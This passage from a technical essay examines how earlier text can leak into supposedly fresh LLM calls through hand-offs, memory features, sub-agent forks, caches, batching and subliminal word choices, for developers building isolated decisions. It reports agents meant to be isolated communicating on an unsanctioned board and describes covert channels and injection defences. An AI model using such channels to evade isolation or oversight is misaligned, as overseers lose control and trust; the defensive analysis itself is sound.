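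Mutual information is an average, so it also depends on how common each kind of letter is. If only one letter in a hundred is angry, the same rule transmits just 0.08 bits, even though an angry customer's chance of a refund still goes from 0 to 100%.

Pinsker's inequality gives a limit, based on the number of bits the hand-off carries, on how far the probability of a refund moves on average from its overall rate. To guarantee an average shift below one percentage point this way, the hand-off would have to carry less than about 0.0003 bits. Restricting the hand-off to a few values can't ensure that, because even two values can carry a full bit. A small set of values makes the hand-off much easier to inspect, but the developer still has to check that the model chooses among them for the right reasons.

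How much information about $S$ can pass through many calls depends on how they are connected. In a series where each call sees only the previous call's output, information about $S$ can be lost at each step but never gained. Sending the same hand-off to 20 calls doesn't add any either. But if an early step writes 20 separate yes-or-no hand-offs, together they can carry 20 bits, enough to tell about a million letters apart.

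Checking the hand-offs one at a time may miss information that they reveal only in combination. *Intransitive Non-Interference for Cryptographic Purposes* (Backes and Pfitzmann, 2003) warns that two pieces of data can each carry no information about a secret and together reveal all of it. Suppose the first hand-off contains either "customer" or "buyer", depending on a coin flip. The second contains the same word if the letter was angry and the other word if it wasn't. Each call sees a random word, but anyone who compares the two can tell whether the letter was angry. An ordinary summariser is unlikely to do this by accident, so the warning matters most when a model or an attacker is trying to get information through.

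Errors add up over many calls, as they did over the turns in the running-total example. If each of 20 hand-offs independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 64%.

### Deleting text that the model has already read

A developer might start with a single context and delete the earlier text just before the decision. According to Chlon and Huang's deleted-evidence lemma, this works as well as a fresh context if the model rebuilds its memory from the remaining text $R$ alone, because the new memory then has the same distribution whatever the deleted text contained.

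The proof is by induction. The first internal state depends only on $R$ and chance, and each later state depends only on $R$, the earlier states and more chance, so no state depends on the deleted text. This requires the random choices to be independent of the deleted text once $R$ is known. The proof also covers a chain of thought of variable length, as long as its stopping point depends only on what the model has written since the deletion.

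The condition about rebuilding is easy to violate. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, computes numbers for each token it reads, and the software normally stores them in a cache for reuse. The numbers for a later token reflect the earlier tokens. If the shop's program deletes the customer's letter but keeps the cached numbers for the summary, those numbers still contain traces of the letter, and blocking attention to the letter doesn't remove those traces. The program has to recompute everything after the deleted passage, though it can keep the cache for the text before it.

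Settings can also carry traces of deleted data. Chlon and Huang don't allow the rebuilt run to reuse a setting that was chosen using that data. The shop would break this rule if it set the temperature according to how angry the letter was and kept that setting after deleting the letter.

The lemma treats the remaining text as given and doesn't cover how it was produced. If a model wrote the summary after reading the letter, deleting the letter removes its direct influence on the decision but doesn't change the summary. Similarly, removing Shakespeare's plays late didn't change the reasoning that models had already written.

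### The same problem in computer security

Security researchers have studied this kind of separation for decades. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined a property called non-interference. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does has any effect on what the second group sees. For every sequence of commands $w$ and every user $u$ in the second group,

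$$\text{output}_u(w) = \text{output}_u(w \text{ without the first group's commands}).$$

As in the deleted-evidence lemma, the test is to remove something and check whether the result stays the same. Because this requires comparing two runs, a single transcript cannot show that a system passes.

If we treat the letter as the first group's commands and the refund decision as the output, full non-interference means that the letter has no effect on the decision. A fresh context is a weaker guarantee, because the letter can still influence the decision through the hand-off. Goguen and Meseguer also considered policies that let two groups communicate only through a specified channel, but Rushby (1992) says in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* that their original way of formalising this was incorrect. He credits Haigh and Young with the first really satisfactory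 definition.

Rushby's main example is a device that encrypts messages before they go out onto a network. Its "red" side receives readable messages, and its "black" side sends them out. The body of each message passes through an encryption unit, while the header goes through a bypass because the network has to read the address. The policy allows information to go from red to black only through these two components. Rushby calls specifying what the components must do "a separate problem." A bypass that copied the whole message would satisfy the policy but leak everything, much like a summary that repeats the whole letter.

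Goguen and Meseguer also exclude cases where someone infers forbidden information from permitted information. The same can happen with a hand-off. If translated threats are always phrased unusually, the model in the last call may recognise a threat as a surrogate. This is compatible with conditional independence, because the model infers it from $R$.

Since a language model's output is random, the security definitions have to use probabilities. Backes and Pfitzmann give one user a random bit and measure how often another user can guess it. Under perfect separation, the second user guesses correctly no more than half the time, though they also allow small errors. Suppose David's agent pays in 40% of runs after a default threat and 38% after a surrogate threat. If the two threats are equally likely, a person who sees one decision can guess the type of threat correctly at most 51% of the time.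 A person who sees many decisions could do better.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) applies non-interference directly to agents. It defines a small programming language in which a program can copy a conversation, clear it or add a prompt, and gives a machine-checked proof that every program in the language satisfies a probabilistic form of non-interference. The theorem doesn't cover information that leaks through whether a program finishes. If the shop's summariser crashes on abusive letters, for example, someone who sees that a decision is missing can infer that the letter may have been abusive.

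An instruction to ignore the letter provides no such guarantee, even if the model obeys it. *AgentSecBench* (2026) tests defences on agents whose context contains, for instance, a secret that the current user isn't allowed to see, and records whether the secret is still visible to the model under each defence. A model that withholds the secret because of an instruction and a model that never received it may produce the same outputs, but only in the second case has the defence made it impossible for the secret to influence them.

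### A missing guarantee is not evidence of influence

A single chain of thought lacks the guarantee because $S$ is still in the context, but this doesn't prove that $S$ influences the response. Any influence may be too small to matter, as the results with fine-tuned models suggest. A translator that fails in a third of cases could also make separate contexts worse than a good single chain.

A developer needs different kinds of evidence for a single chain and for separate contexts. The direct test for a single chain is to compare decisions with and without the earlier text. If the model gives in about 40% of the time, measuring the difference to within one percentage point, at two standard errors, takes about 19,000 runs with the text and 19,000 without it for a single scenario. A new model version or a different description of the threat requires a new test.

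With separate contexts, the developer can check the text passed from one call to the next. If 300 translations of a scenario all match the reference text word for word, the developer can be 95% confident that $\varepsilon$ and the shift in the decision are both below 1%. The developer can then change the model used for the last call without repeating the test, as long as the new model's response is compared with its own response to the default threat. Translations that are only close in meaning don't count towards the 300, and the calculation assumes that nothing except the checked text carries information about $S$ into the new call.

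## Whether anything besides the prompt reaches a new call

Checking the hand-offs is enough only if nothing else connects the first step to the decision. The software around the model may add text to the new context without the developer noticing, though the model still responds only to its context in that case. The response may also depend on something other than text, such as rounding errors or a change of model version. Extra text is much more likely to matter in practice.

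Let $U$ be everything apart from the hand-off $R$ that affects the last call, including chance. The response is a function of $R$ and $U$, and the guarantee of a fresh context holds if $U$ is independent of the earlier material $S$ once $R$ is known. A fixed system prompt meets this condition. It may well change how often the shop gives refunds, but it does so equally after a polite letter and a furious one. Random rounding errors also meet the condition, but a saved note that the customer was furious doesn't, because it carries information about $S$ that $R$ may leave out.

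### Text that a product adds

Someone at the shop might try to get a fresh context by opening a new chat in ChatGPT and pasting in the summary. If memory is on, the new chat can also draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. If they summarised the letter in an earlier chat, details from the letter could reach the new one.

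Claude's app has a similar feature, which is on by default for individual plans. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude saves topics during a chat, so if a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation can take this into account. Deleting a chat doesn't remove the memories that came from it, which is also true of saved memories in ChatGPT.

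Both companies offer more private kinds of chat, described in OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*, but these keep out different things:

| Kind of chat | Existing memories | Other personal settings |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, temporary and personalized | Can enter | Custom instructions and plugins can enter |
| ChatGPT, temporary and unpersonalized | Kept out | Custom instructions and plugins kept out |
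| Claude, incognito | Kept out | Styles and preferences can enter |
| Claude, memory off for one chat | Kept out, and no search of past chats | The switch doesn't affect them |

ChatGPT's temporary chats gained access to saved memories in late August 2026, according to Zahn (2026), in *ChatGPT*, so older advice to use one for a clean test is out of date. For a clean test, the user now has to choose the unpersonalized version before sending the first message.

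Personal settings that stay the same for every letter can't reveal which letter the shop received. They could still cause trouble for David, because if he had explained surrogate goals in his preferences, an incognito chat with Claude could include that explanation even when ScamCo threatens to spread rumours.

Even in an unpersonalized temporary chat, text from earlier conversations can still reach the model. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT can use in rare, high-risk situations involving suicide, self-harm or harm to others. OpenAI introduced them so that earlier conversations would change later responses. In its tests with several conversations, the notes and related training improved the rate of safe responses by 52% in harm-to-others cases. An ordinary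 product complaint won't trigger them, but a researcher who pastes violent threats into ChatGPT all day might.

Users of a chat app can't easily check what entered the context. ChatGPT may list sources below a response, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor and that the memory summary in the settings also omits details. A user could test for carryover by mentioning an unusual fact in one chat and asking about it in another. If the fact comes back, something is carrying text between chats. If it doesn't, the test is inconclusive, because ChatGPT doesn't search the history for every response.

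Developers have more control when their program calls the model directly. These calls are stateless by default, but both companies can also store conversations on their servers. With OpenAI's conversation objects, a program can continue a conversation across sessions, devices or jobs, and the stored items don't expire after 30 days as saved responses normally do. Anthropic is testing message threads, in which each request sends only the new messages and the server supplies the rest. A thread expires five minutes after its last request. Storing a conversation doesn't add its text to a later context, but referring to it in a request does.

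When a program continues from a previous response, the old instructions don't carry over, according to OpenAI's *Compact a response*. A developer who notices this might wrongly conclude that the context is fresh, when it still contains the earlier messages.

The number of input tokens is a quick way to check whether extra text reached the new call. In one of Anthropic's examples, a request containing only "Hello, Claude" uses 12 input tokens, too few to include a page-long letter. The shop could send the same summary and refund rule twice, once after processing the letter and once without processing it first, then compare the totals, including any tokens that the service counts separately as cached. A large difference means that extra text got in. Equal totals are reassuring but don't prove that the texts were the same, since "angry" could replace "polite" without changing the count, so the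 developer should also log the complete request.

### Sub-agents that start with the whole conversation

A sub-agent that Claude Code starts as a fork begins with the main agent's whole conversation instead of a fresh context. Fork mode is on by default in current versions, so Claude can start a fork without the user asking for one. If the shop's main agent has read the furious letter and forks itself to decide on the refund, the fork has the letter in its context when it decides.

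Only the fork's final result returns to the main conversation, so the main transcript can look tidy even though the fork's work wasn't isolated from the letter.

Resuming an old sub-agent causes a similar problem, because the sub-agent keeps its full history, including earlier tool calls, results and reasoning. If a shop resumed the same refund sub-agent for every complaint, the sub-agent would build up a history of earlier judgements like those that shifted models' answers in Temkit's experiments.

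Other coding agents may also copy conversations to their sub-agents. In *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, a user of OpenAI's Codex compared a session that started 360 sub-agents from a long conversation with a new session that started 352. The long conversation used 2.6 times as much of the user's allowance. Another user read the source code with Codex's help and concluded that sub-agents inherit the retained conversation by default, without the reasoning and tool-call records. This is one user's reading of one version of the code, but the difference in usage is consistent with it.

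Copying the conversation can make sense when the goal is to protect the main agent. In *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026), an agent inspects untrusted material in a disposable branch. The branch inherits the main agent's context, reads the material and can return only an answer in a permitted form, such as one from a fixed list. This helps keep malicious instructions on a web page out of the main context. The researchers observed no successful attack in 1,320 test episodes with the full system's protections.

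David needs protection in the opposite direction. His main agent has read that ScamCo will only burn its own money, and the sub-agent that decides whether to pay must not have that information. Restricting what the sub-agent can send back doesn't keep it out. When a product describes its sub-agents as isolated, a developer needs to find out whether the product restricts what goes into them or what comes out.

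The most direct check is to read the sub-agent's own transcript, starting with its first message. Claude Code stores these transcripts in separate files. Another check is to delegate the same task from a short conversation and from a long one. If the sub-agent's first request is longer when the main conversation is longer, the sub-agent is probably receiving a copy of that conversation.

### Files, tools and messages

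A sub-agent with a fresh context can still read earlier text that was saved to a file. In Claude Code, a sub-agent starts in the main conversation's current working directory, so if the first step saved the customer's letter there, a sub-agent that can read files can open it. Anthropic offers an option to give a sub-agent its own copy of the repository, which keeps its edits separate from the main agent's but doesn't hide a letter that is already part of the repository.

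Even names can pass information to a new call. Most of Claude Code's sub-agents receive a snapshot of the repository that shows the current branch and recent commits. A commit called "Summarise furious kettle letter" would reveal that the letter was angry, defeating the purpose of a neutral summary. Sub-agents with the messaging tool also get a list of other named agents in the session. If David's main agent called one of them "surrogate-threat-detector", that name could appear in the context used for the decision.

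Agents can also exchange messages while they work. The agent that launched a sub-agent can send it corrections, and earlier text can influence those corrections just as it can influence the task message. Agents may also find channels nobody meant to provide. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board in July 2026.

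Shared storage can connect calls that are days apart. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that saves a confidential revenue forecast in one session. Three days later, in a new session, a user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the forecast from memory and includes it. Both the memory request and the report would look ordinary to anyone who examined only the second session.

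The auditing program NeuroTaint works from a complete log of prompts, reasoning, tool use and memory operations. It first looks for content from an earlier source in a later action, including paraphrases. If it finds none, it tests whether the source influenced the choice of action, for example by replacing the source with neutral text and checking whether the agent would still take the same action. In a benchmark of 400 scenarios based on 20 agent frameworks, it detected 93.5% of the flows from source to action, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real.

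The shop could also use the replacement test by putting a neutral letter in the shared folder, keeping the summary fixed and checking whether refund decisions change over many runs. It's usually better to give the decision call no tools. A refund decision based on a two-sentence summary doesn't need tools, and neither does David's choice between paying and refusing.

### Stored numbers from earlier calls

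Model providers often store the numbers a model computes for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them in later calls that begin with identical text. This doesn't let the rest of the earlier prompt influence the new call, because a token's numbers don't depend on the text after it. If every refund call starts with the shop's refund rule, the stored numbers for the rule are the same ones the new call would have computed.

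Stored numbers carry information from earlier text if the model computed them with that text in front. For example, a summary's stored numbers still reflect a letter that came before it, even after the letter is deleted. A service avoids this if it reuses stored numbers only for an opening stretch of the prompt that exactly matches the start of an earlier one. A fork in Claude Code that reuses its parent's stored numbers gains no new information, because its context already contains the parent's conversation.

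Even harmless reuse can change the rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, gives an example. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

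Suppose the software processes tokens in blocks of 32, and a prompt has 80 stored tokens and 48 new ones. If it handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the stored tokens and two for the new ones. If nothing is stored, the same 128 tokens fit into four blocks. This different grouping changes the order in which the software adds up the numbers, so the results may differ slightly.

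A developer who runs the model on their own computers can compare the token probabilities it produces with and without stored numbers. Tiny differences are probably due to rounding, but a large difference suggests the software reused numbers from the wrong context. With a commercial service, the developer mostly has to rely on the provider's description.

### Other requests on the same server

Providers process requests from many users together in batches to use their hardware efficiently. Other people's requests don't enter the context, but they can affect the rounding. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, and the software may divide up its sums differently for small and large batches. Thinking Machines considers this the main reason nearly all language model services give varying answers at temperature 0.

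The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different replies, which were identical for the first 102 tokens, until they gave Feynman's birthplace. Of the 1,000 runs, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When two continuations have almost equal probabilities, a tiny rounding difference can determine which one the model produces. The contexts differ from then on, so the replies can diverge further.

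Thinking Machines then changed the software so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 replies were identical. The new software was slower. In a separate test with the smaller Qwen3-8B, the usual software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short replies, the first version of the new software took 55, and an improved version took 42.

For most purposes these rounding effects are noise. They are most visible at temperature 0, where they can decide which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. If David's agent samples its answers and pays 40% of the time, tiny changes in the probabilities will change the wording of individual replies but should hardly affect how often it pays. Getting two different answers to the same prompt therefore doesn't show that hidden text got into the context.

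Server load can still correlate with the earlier text without carrying its content. Complaints may be angrier just before Christmas, when servers might also be busier. The shop's program might send more requests after a long letter, making its own batches larger. Neither is likely to noticeably affect refunds, but anyone comparing two conditions should alternate between them so that both run under similar load.

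Software that removes the effect of batch size also allows a much more sensitive test for hidden influence. The shop could run the refund prompt before and after the model reads the letter and compare the probabilities to the last digit. If the model, software and hardware were the same, any difference would mean that something other than the supplied text had affected the computation. With ordinary software, rounding differences could hide a very small influence.

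In some models, the content of other requests in the same batch could also affect the response. A mixture-of-experts model has several sub-networks, called experts, in many of its layers, and sends each token to only a few of them. Mixtral-8×7B, for example, has eight experts per layer and uses at most two for each token. Some systems limit how many tokens each expert can take from a batch. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) explains that one user's tokens can then fill an expert that another user's tokens would otherwise have used.

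Suppose a batch contains two requests of two tokens each. All four tokens would go to the same expert, but that expert can take only two. The earlier request gets both places, and the later request's tokens skip the expert or go to a different one, which can change the later request's output. The choice of expert depends on the text, so the result depends on the other request's content as well as its length.

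Mixtral sets no such limit by default, and Hayes and colleagues confirmed that it doesn't have the problem. When they added a tight limit, other requests in the batch could change the model's most likely answer to 1 + 1, but with a looser limit the answer stayed the same.

In 2024, Hayes and colleagues considered it common to train and deploy models with limits of this kind. It's unclear whether current closed models still use them, because that depends on details of the providers' software. Qwen3-235B is also a mixture-of-experts model, and its 1,000 identical replies suggest a tight limit wasn't affecting it in that test. But all the requests used the same prompt, so this is only weak evidence about batches with varied text.

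Even with a limit, the customer's letter would rarely affect its own refund decision this way. The summarising call has to finish before the decision can start, so the two can't share a batch. The decision's batch could include another customer's letter, or a parallel call that is still processing the first customer's letter. On their own servers, developers can remove the limit or test the same prompt alongside different requests. Users of a commercial service would have to ask the provider.

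### Changes to the model itself

The function $p$ stays fixed during ordinary use, but providers release new versions, which may be trained on earlier conversations. OpenAI may train on chats from personal ChatGPT accounts, and on information remembered from them, if the user has left the relevant setting on. It doesn't train on API data without explicit consent, and by default it doesn't train on content from business accounts.

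A letter in the training data could in principle affect how a future model responds to similar letters. But the summary and the refund decision are usually seconds apart, and training and releasing a new version takes far longer. If a system updated its parameters after each conversation, the letter could change $p$ before the model made the decision.

An unnoticed change of model version is a more practical concern. In Claude Code, a developer can choose a model by a general name such as "opus", which Anthropic can later point to a newer version, or by a full identifier such as "claude-opus-5-5". If the shop measured its refund rate with one version in October and another in December, the difference might come entirely from the version rather than the letters. The developer can also set up fallback models, which take over if the chosen one is unavailable.

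The main agent may also choose which model the sub-agent uses. In Claude Code, Claude can specify the model when it starts a sub-agent, and in recent versions it can also set the sub-agent's effort level if the user asks for a particular one. If Claude picks the model after reading the letter, that choice becomes part of the hand-off. A developer can prevent this with a setting that makes Claude Code ignore Claude's choice of model, and can check which model a sub-agent is using by listing the running tasks.

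### A checklist for designers

- Make the decision through the programming interface, and log the complete request. Check that it doesn't refer to a stored conversation or an earlier response.
- Send the same hand-off with and without the first step, and compare the input token counts.
- If you use sub-agents, start a new one for each decision, turn off automatic forking, and read its transcript from the first message.
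- Give the decision call no tools, memory or messages from other agents. If it needs files, put only those files in a separate folder with neutral names.
- Fix the model version and settings before the first step reads anything, and discard or rerun tests in which a fallback model took over.
- When comparing default and surrogate threats, alternate between them so that changes in server load or software affect both.
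- If small differences matter, run the model on your own hardware with software that gives the same result for every batch size.

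## What the text passed between steps can carry

Once a developer has shut off memory, tools and shared files, earlier text can influence the decision only through the text passed between steps. Anyone who reads that text can spot some leaks, but others are slight preferences for one wording over another, which show up only across thousands of texts.

### Leaks that a reader can spot

Suppose a user asks whether Tower Bridge or the Brooklyn Bridge is older, and adds that it must be Tower Bridge. The guess is wrong, since the Brooklyn Bridge opened in 1883 and Tower Bridge in 1894. A model that splits up the question might write the sub-question "How many years before the Brooklyn Bridge did Tower Bridge open?" Answering this in a fresh context doesn't help, because the sub-question contains the user's guess. A sub-question like "In what year did Tower Bridge open?" leaves the guess out. In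 experiments by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, answering sub-questions separately reduced this kind of bias but didn't eliminate it.

A summary can pass on the first model's judgements. "Customer claims the kettle stopped heating" describes the same fault as "Kettle stopped heating", but "claims" casts doubt on the complaint. A summary can also do this by leaving facts out, even if every word is neutral and true. If the first model mentions that the customer has bought from the company for twelve years when the letter is polite, but not when it is rude, rude customers may get fewer refunds even though the second call's input contains no rude words.

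In David's case, a leak is any sign that ScamCo originally threatened to burn money. The translator might describe the threat in several ways:

| Translated threat | What it gives away |
|---|---|
| ScamCo will spread rumours instead of burning 1,000 dollars | The original threat |
| ScamCo will do the equivalent of spreading rumours, at a cost of 1,000 dollars | That the rumours stand in for something else |
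| ScamCo will spread rumours, at a cost of 1,000 dollars | Nothing about the burning |

A search for the word "burn" catches the first version but misses the one with "the equivalent of". Suppose the agent pays in 40% of runs after the clean version, but in only 10% after "the equivalent of", because it suspects there won't be any rumours. If the translator uses that phrase one time in five, the agent pays in 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 34% of runs. With the fee and threat cost from the earlier example, ScamCo's average gain falls from 600 dollars to 360.

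The program can also leak text by passing on too much. The detector that Oesterheld and colleagues built replies in five numbered lines. One line describes the threat, and the last ends in "DETECTED" or "MISSING". The program needs only that final word to decide whether to call the translator. If it forwarded the whole reply to the last call, the agent would read about the burning money even if the translation was good.

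### Leaks that pass through several messages

Long tasks often have more than one hand-off, and each can pass on information from the one before. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives an example with GPT-4.1 nano. The user's first message says that they live in Paris. The program shows the model only the five most recent messages, so message 1 is no longer in context when the model writes message 8. But message 1 was in context when the model wrote message 4, which contains a clue to the user's location. Message 4 is in context when the model writes message 8, and message 8 still reveals roughly where the user lives.

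Ohrimenko calls a reply tainted by a message if its context included that message or another reply the message had already tainted. In the example, message 1 taints messages 2, 4, 6 and 8, and a program has to delete all of them to be sure of removing its influence. The rule is strict, because a tainted reply may contain no trace of the original message. But it covers only the model's replies, so it can miss influence that passes through the user. If the user reads message 4 and then mentions a nearby museum in message 5, message 5 also passes on the location, but the rule doesn't count it as tainted.

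DeLLM, Ohrimenko's system for deleting messages, records which messages were in context when the model wrote each reply. It also gives the model only the past messages relevant to the current question. If every context contained the full history, deleting an early message would require deleting every reply after it.

A shop could keep the same kind of record for its scaffold. Suppose one call turns the customer's letter into notes, another turns the notes into a summary, and a third decides on the refund from the summary. The third call never sees the letter or the notes, but the letter still taints its decision. Checking that the summary matches the notes wouldn't reveal a judgement that was already in the notes.

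Files can extend such a chain across fresh contexts. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studies ideas that spread among agents through ordinary persuasion. The researchers put an idea into one agent's system prompt, and that agent passed it to others in messages. Agents also wrote the idea into files, which preserved it when their contexts were cleared. The idea did not spread to agents that had been explicitly warned about self-propagating ideas.

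### Traces in the choice of words

Text passed between steps can also carry traces that no reader would recognise. The best-known evidence is subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's output although the output never mentions the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the standard set-up, in which researchers tell a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on those lists, and the student sometimes starts to favour cats.

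One possible remedy is to delete the tell-tale parts of the output. Kim and Choi tested this in *A balloon effect* (2026), using two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They gave each model one of 16 traits, such as a love of ravens or a feeling of anger, and had it continue lists in one of six formats without words, such as three-digit numbers or strings of punctuation. They looked for a character that the model used more often in a particular position than a neutral model did. Then they banned that character, had the model write new lists, and repeated the search.

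A model with a strong preference for slugs, for example, wrote 8 as the second digit slightly too often. When 8 was banned in that position, the model wrote 3 too often as the third digit, and when that was banned too, it wrote 8 too often as the third digit. After one more ban, no clear difference remained.

Kim and Choi found a tell-tale character in 131 of 192 combinations of model, trait and format. In 102 of those 131 (78%), banning the character failed because a new one appeared. Neutral system prompts produced no such sequence in 24 runs.

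To test whether the new characters were specific to the trait, Kim and Choi applied the same bans to eight versions of Qwen, each with a preference for a different animal. They split each version's output in half and compared the halves. In 45 of 48 cases, a half was most similar to the other half from the same version, compared with 6 expected by chance.

Some of the traces reflect what the trait means. A love of lions raised the share of numbers of 700 or more by 6.6 percentage points, while a love of mice lowered it by 1.1. Across 28 animals, heavier and faster ones tended to go with larger numbers. A designer who assumes numbers are neutral data could easily overlook this.

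These traces are faint. Each comparison used two sets of 12,288 answers per model, and in the slug example a gap of just half a percentage point counted as a difference. An observer could learn almost nothing about the summariser's instructions from one short summary. But a slight bias repeated in every hand-off could still change how often David's agent pays.

Number lists are also very different from the text that a summariser or translator writes. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested more similar text in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. They told GPT-4.1 nano in its system prompt to love a particular animal, then instructed it to faithfully paraphrase 1,000 sentences about unrelated subjects such as microscopes. A second model scored every paraphrase for accuracy, and they discarded those that scored 0.95 or less out of 1, along with any that contained words associated with the animal.

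They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. It chose dolphins as its favourite animal 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a neutral model. The gain was 11 points for eagles and 2 to 4 for elephants, wolves and owls, though the result for owls wasn't statistically significant. When the paraphrased sentences insulted dolphins, the gain for dolphins was still 18 points. In another check, they found that the paraphraser had softened or reversed the insult in about 0.3% of the accepted dolphin sentences, which is unlikely to explain the gain.

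No person checked the full set of paraphrases, so subtle differences in meaning are possible. Still, a translation could pass an accuracy check while reflecting the translator's instructions.

### Can such text influence a model that only reads it?

In these studies, a model picks up the trait by training on the text. Gisler and colleagues trained their student model on 10,000 paraphrases ten times over, changing its parameters with each pass. A model deciding on a refund reads one summary without any change to its parameters. The subliminal learning studies therefore show that a writer's instructions can leave traces in faithful text, but not that those traces affect a decision in a fresh context.

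Even with training, the transfer is unreliable. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer of a prompted preference in only one of four models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. *Beyond Owls* (2026) transferred more complex behaviour, including a tendency to hack in an agent task, but the results depended heavily on the exact set-up.

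Other researchers have tested models with fixed parameters. Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*, placed a story about a quiet walk before a question such as whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater ones. They prepared several paraphrases of each sentence in the story, which has no bearing on the question, and measured how the model answered after thousands of random combinations. The log-odds $\ell$ of one answer over the other were close to a simple sum:

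$$\ell(s) \approx \beta + \sum_i \beta_i(s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the chosen paraphrase of sentence $i$, $\beta_i(s_i)$ is its effect, and $\beta$ is a constant. After estimating the effects, the researchers could pick paraphrases that all shifted the model's answer in the same direction. With a six-sentence story, this took Qwen3-8B from answering "no" with 94% probability to answering "yes" with 99.93%. The method also worked on frontier reasoning models, and wordings chosen for one model often influenced others in the same direction.

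These wordings came from a deliberate search, and the sentences in an ordinary hand-off are much less likely to all push the same way. Suppose a text has 20 sentences and each shifts the log-odds by 0.1. If the directions are random, the total shift is typically about 0.45, enough to move an even split to 61% or 39%. If all 20 push the same way, the total is 2, which moves an even split to 88%. Random shifts also average out over many hand-offs, so David's agent would pay consistently less often only if the translator habitually favoured wordings that discourage payment.

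Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, tested messages between agents. They first tried every number from 000 to 999 to find those that made Qwen2.5-7B more likely to name a certain animal. Telling it to love 613, for instance, made it favour lions. They then linked six copies of the model in a chain, with each copy writing a message to the next, and told the first to love the chosen number and spread that love. Afterwards they asked every copy for its favourite animal, with the messages it had sent or received in its context. They excluded the few conversations that mentioned the animal itself.

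Any conversation about a number can change the answers, so the best comparison is with conversations about random numbers. With numbers linked to lions, the first agent named a lion 20 times as often, on average, as with random numbers. The ratio fell to about 6 for the second agent and about 2 for the last. By the end of the chain, the difference was no longer statistically significant for most of the ten animals tested.

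Such multiples make the effect sound larger than it is. With the most effective number, the first agent named a lion 1,386 times as often as the model did without a system prompt. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the model's original rate without a system prompt was at most 0.07%. The last agent's average rate was 3.1 times the original, or at most about 0.2%.

The effect on factual questions was small too. Weckbecker and colleagues used a test of common misconceptions to compare numbers that made the model more truthful with numbers that made it less truthful. By the third agent, the average difference in accuracy was 0.4 percentage points. The messages also openly praised a number, and a developer would notice such praise in a refund summary.

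The surrogate goal experiment comes closest to testing ordinary hand-offs, because a model wrote each translation just after reading the surrogate threat. Any habits in the translator's wording had little effect on average, as far as the experiment's limited precision could show.

The shop could run a more sensitive test. A model would summarise a furious letter and a polite letter about the same fault, and the shop would discard any pair of summaries that differ in their facts. In fresh calls, a model would then decide on refunds from the remaining summaries. If the refund rate is around 70%, a difference of two percentage points would reach three standard errors with about 10,000 decisions for each kind of letter. Neither Boix-Adsera and Tessler nor Weckbecker and colleagues ran such a test, so the size of this effect in everyday summaries is still an open question.

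### Leaving less room for leaks

A designer can reduce all of these leaks by restricting what the hand-off may contain. The tightest restriction is a fixed list of options. The shop's first call might choose among "heating fault", "leak", "damaged on arrival" and "other", and the second call would receive only the chosen option. This keeps out tone and telling phrases, because the model writes no text. The choice can still depend on the customer's anger, and any detail the list doesn't cover is lost. A kettle that gives off sparks would fall under "other", so the program should send cases marked "other" to a person.

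A template keeps more detail by combining fixed text with a few blanks. In the test scenarios of Oesterheld and colleagues, the rumour threat and the burning threat share one blank for the cost, which a program fills with the same amount for both threats. A developer could write a standard sentence about rumours and take only the amount from ScamCo's call. The program should copy the amount, since a model that writes the number could change it.

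The template prevents odd phrasing in the fixed part, but it also removes hints that ScamCo is bluffing, which the translation prompt is meant to preserve. Outside an experiment, nobody supplies the matching default threat in advance, so the developer has to decide which one applies.

Typed fields are a more general version of the same idea. A field might accept only yes or no, one item from a list, or a piece of text. While the model writes its answer, the software blocks every token that would break the required format.

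*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that uses such fields to protect agents from malicious instructions hidden in emails and web pages. Suppose a user wants an agent to check their email and schedule a meeting if somebody has requested one. An isolated model reads the emails and answers only yes or no. If the answer is yes, a second isolated call extracts the meeting details and stores them in a named variable. The main agent passes the variable's name to the calendar without reading its contents.

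So the main agent receives only one bit from the emails, which is too little to contain an instruction. This protects well against hijacking, but it isn't enough for David, because his decision is also only one bit.

### Labels that record the sources

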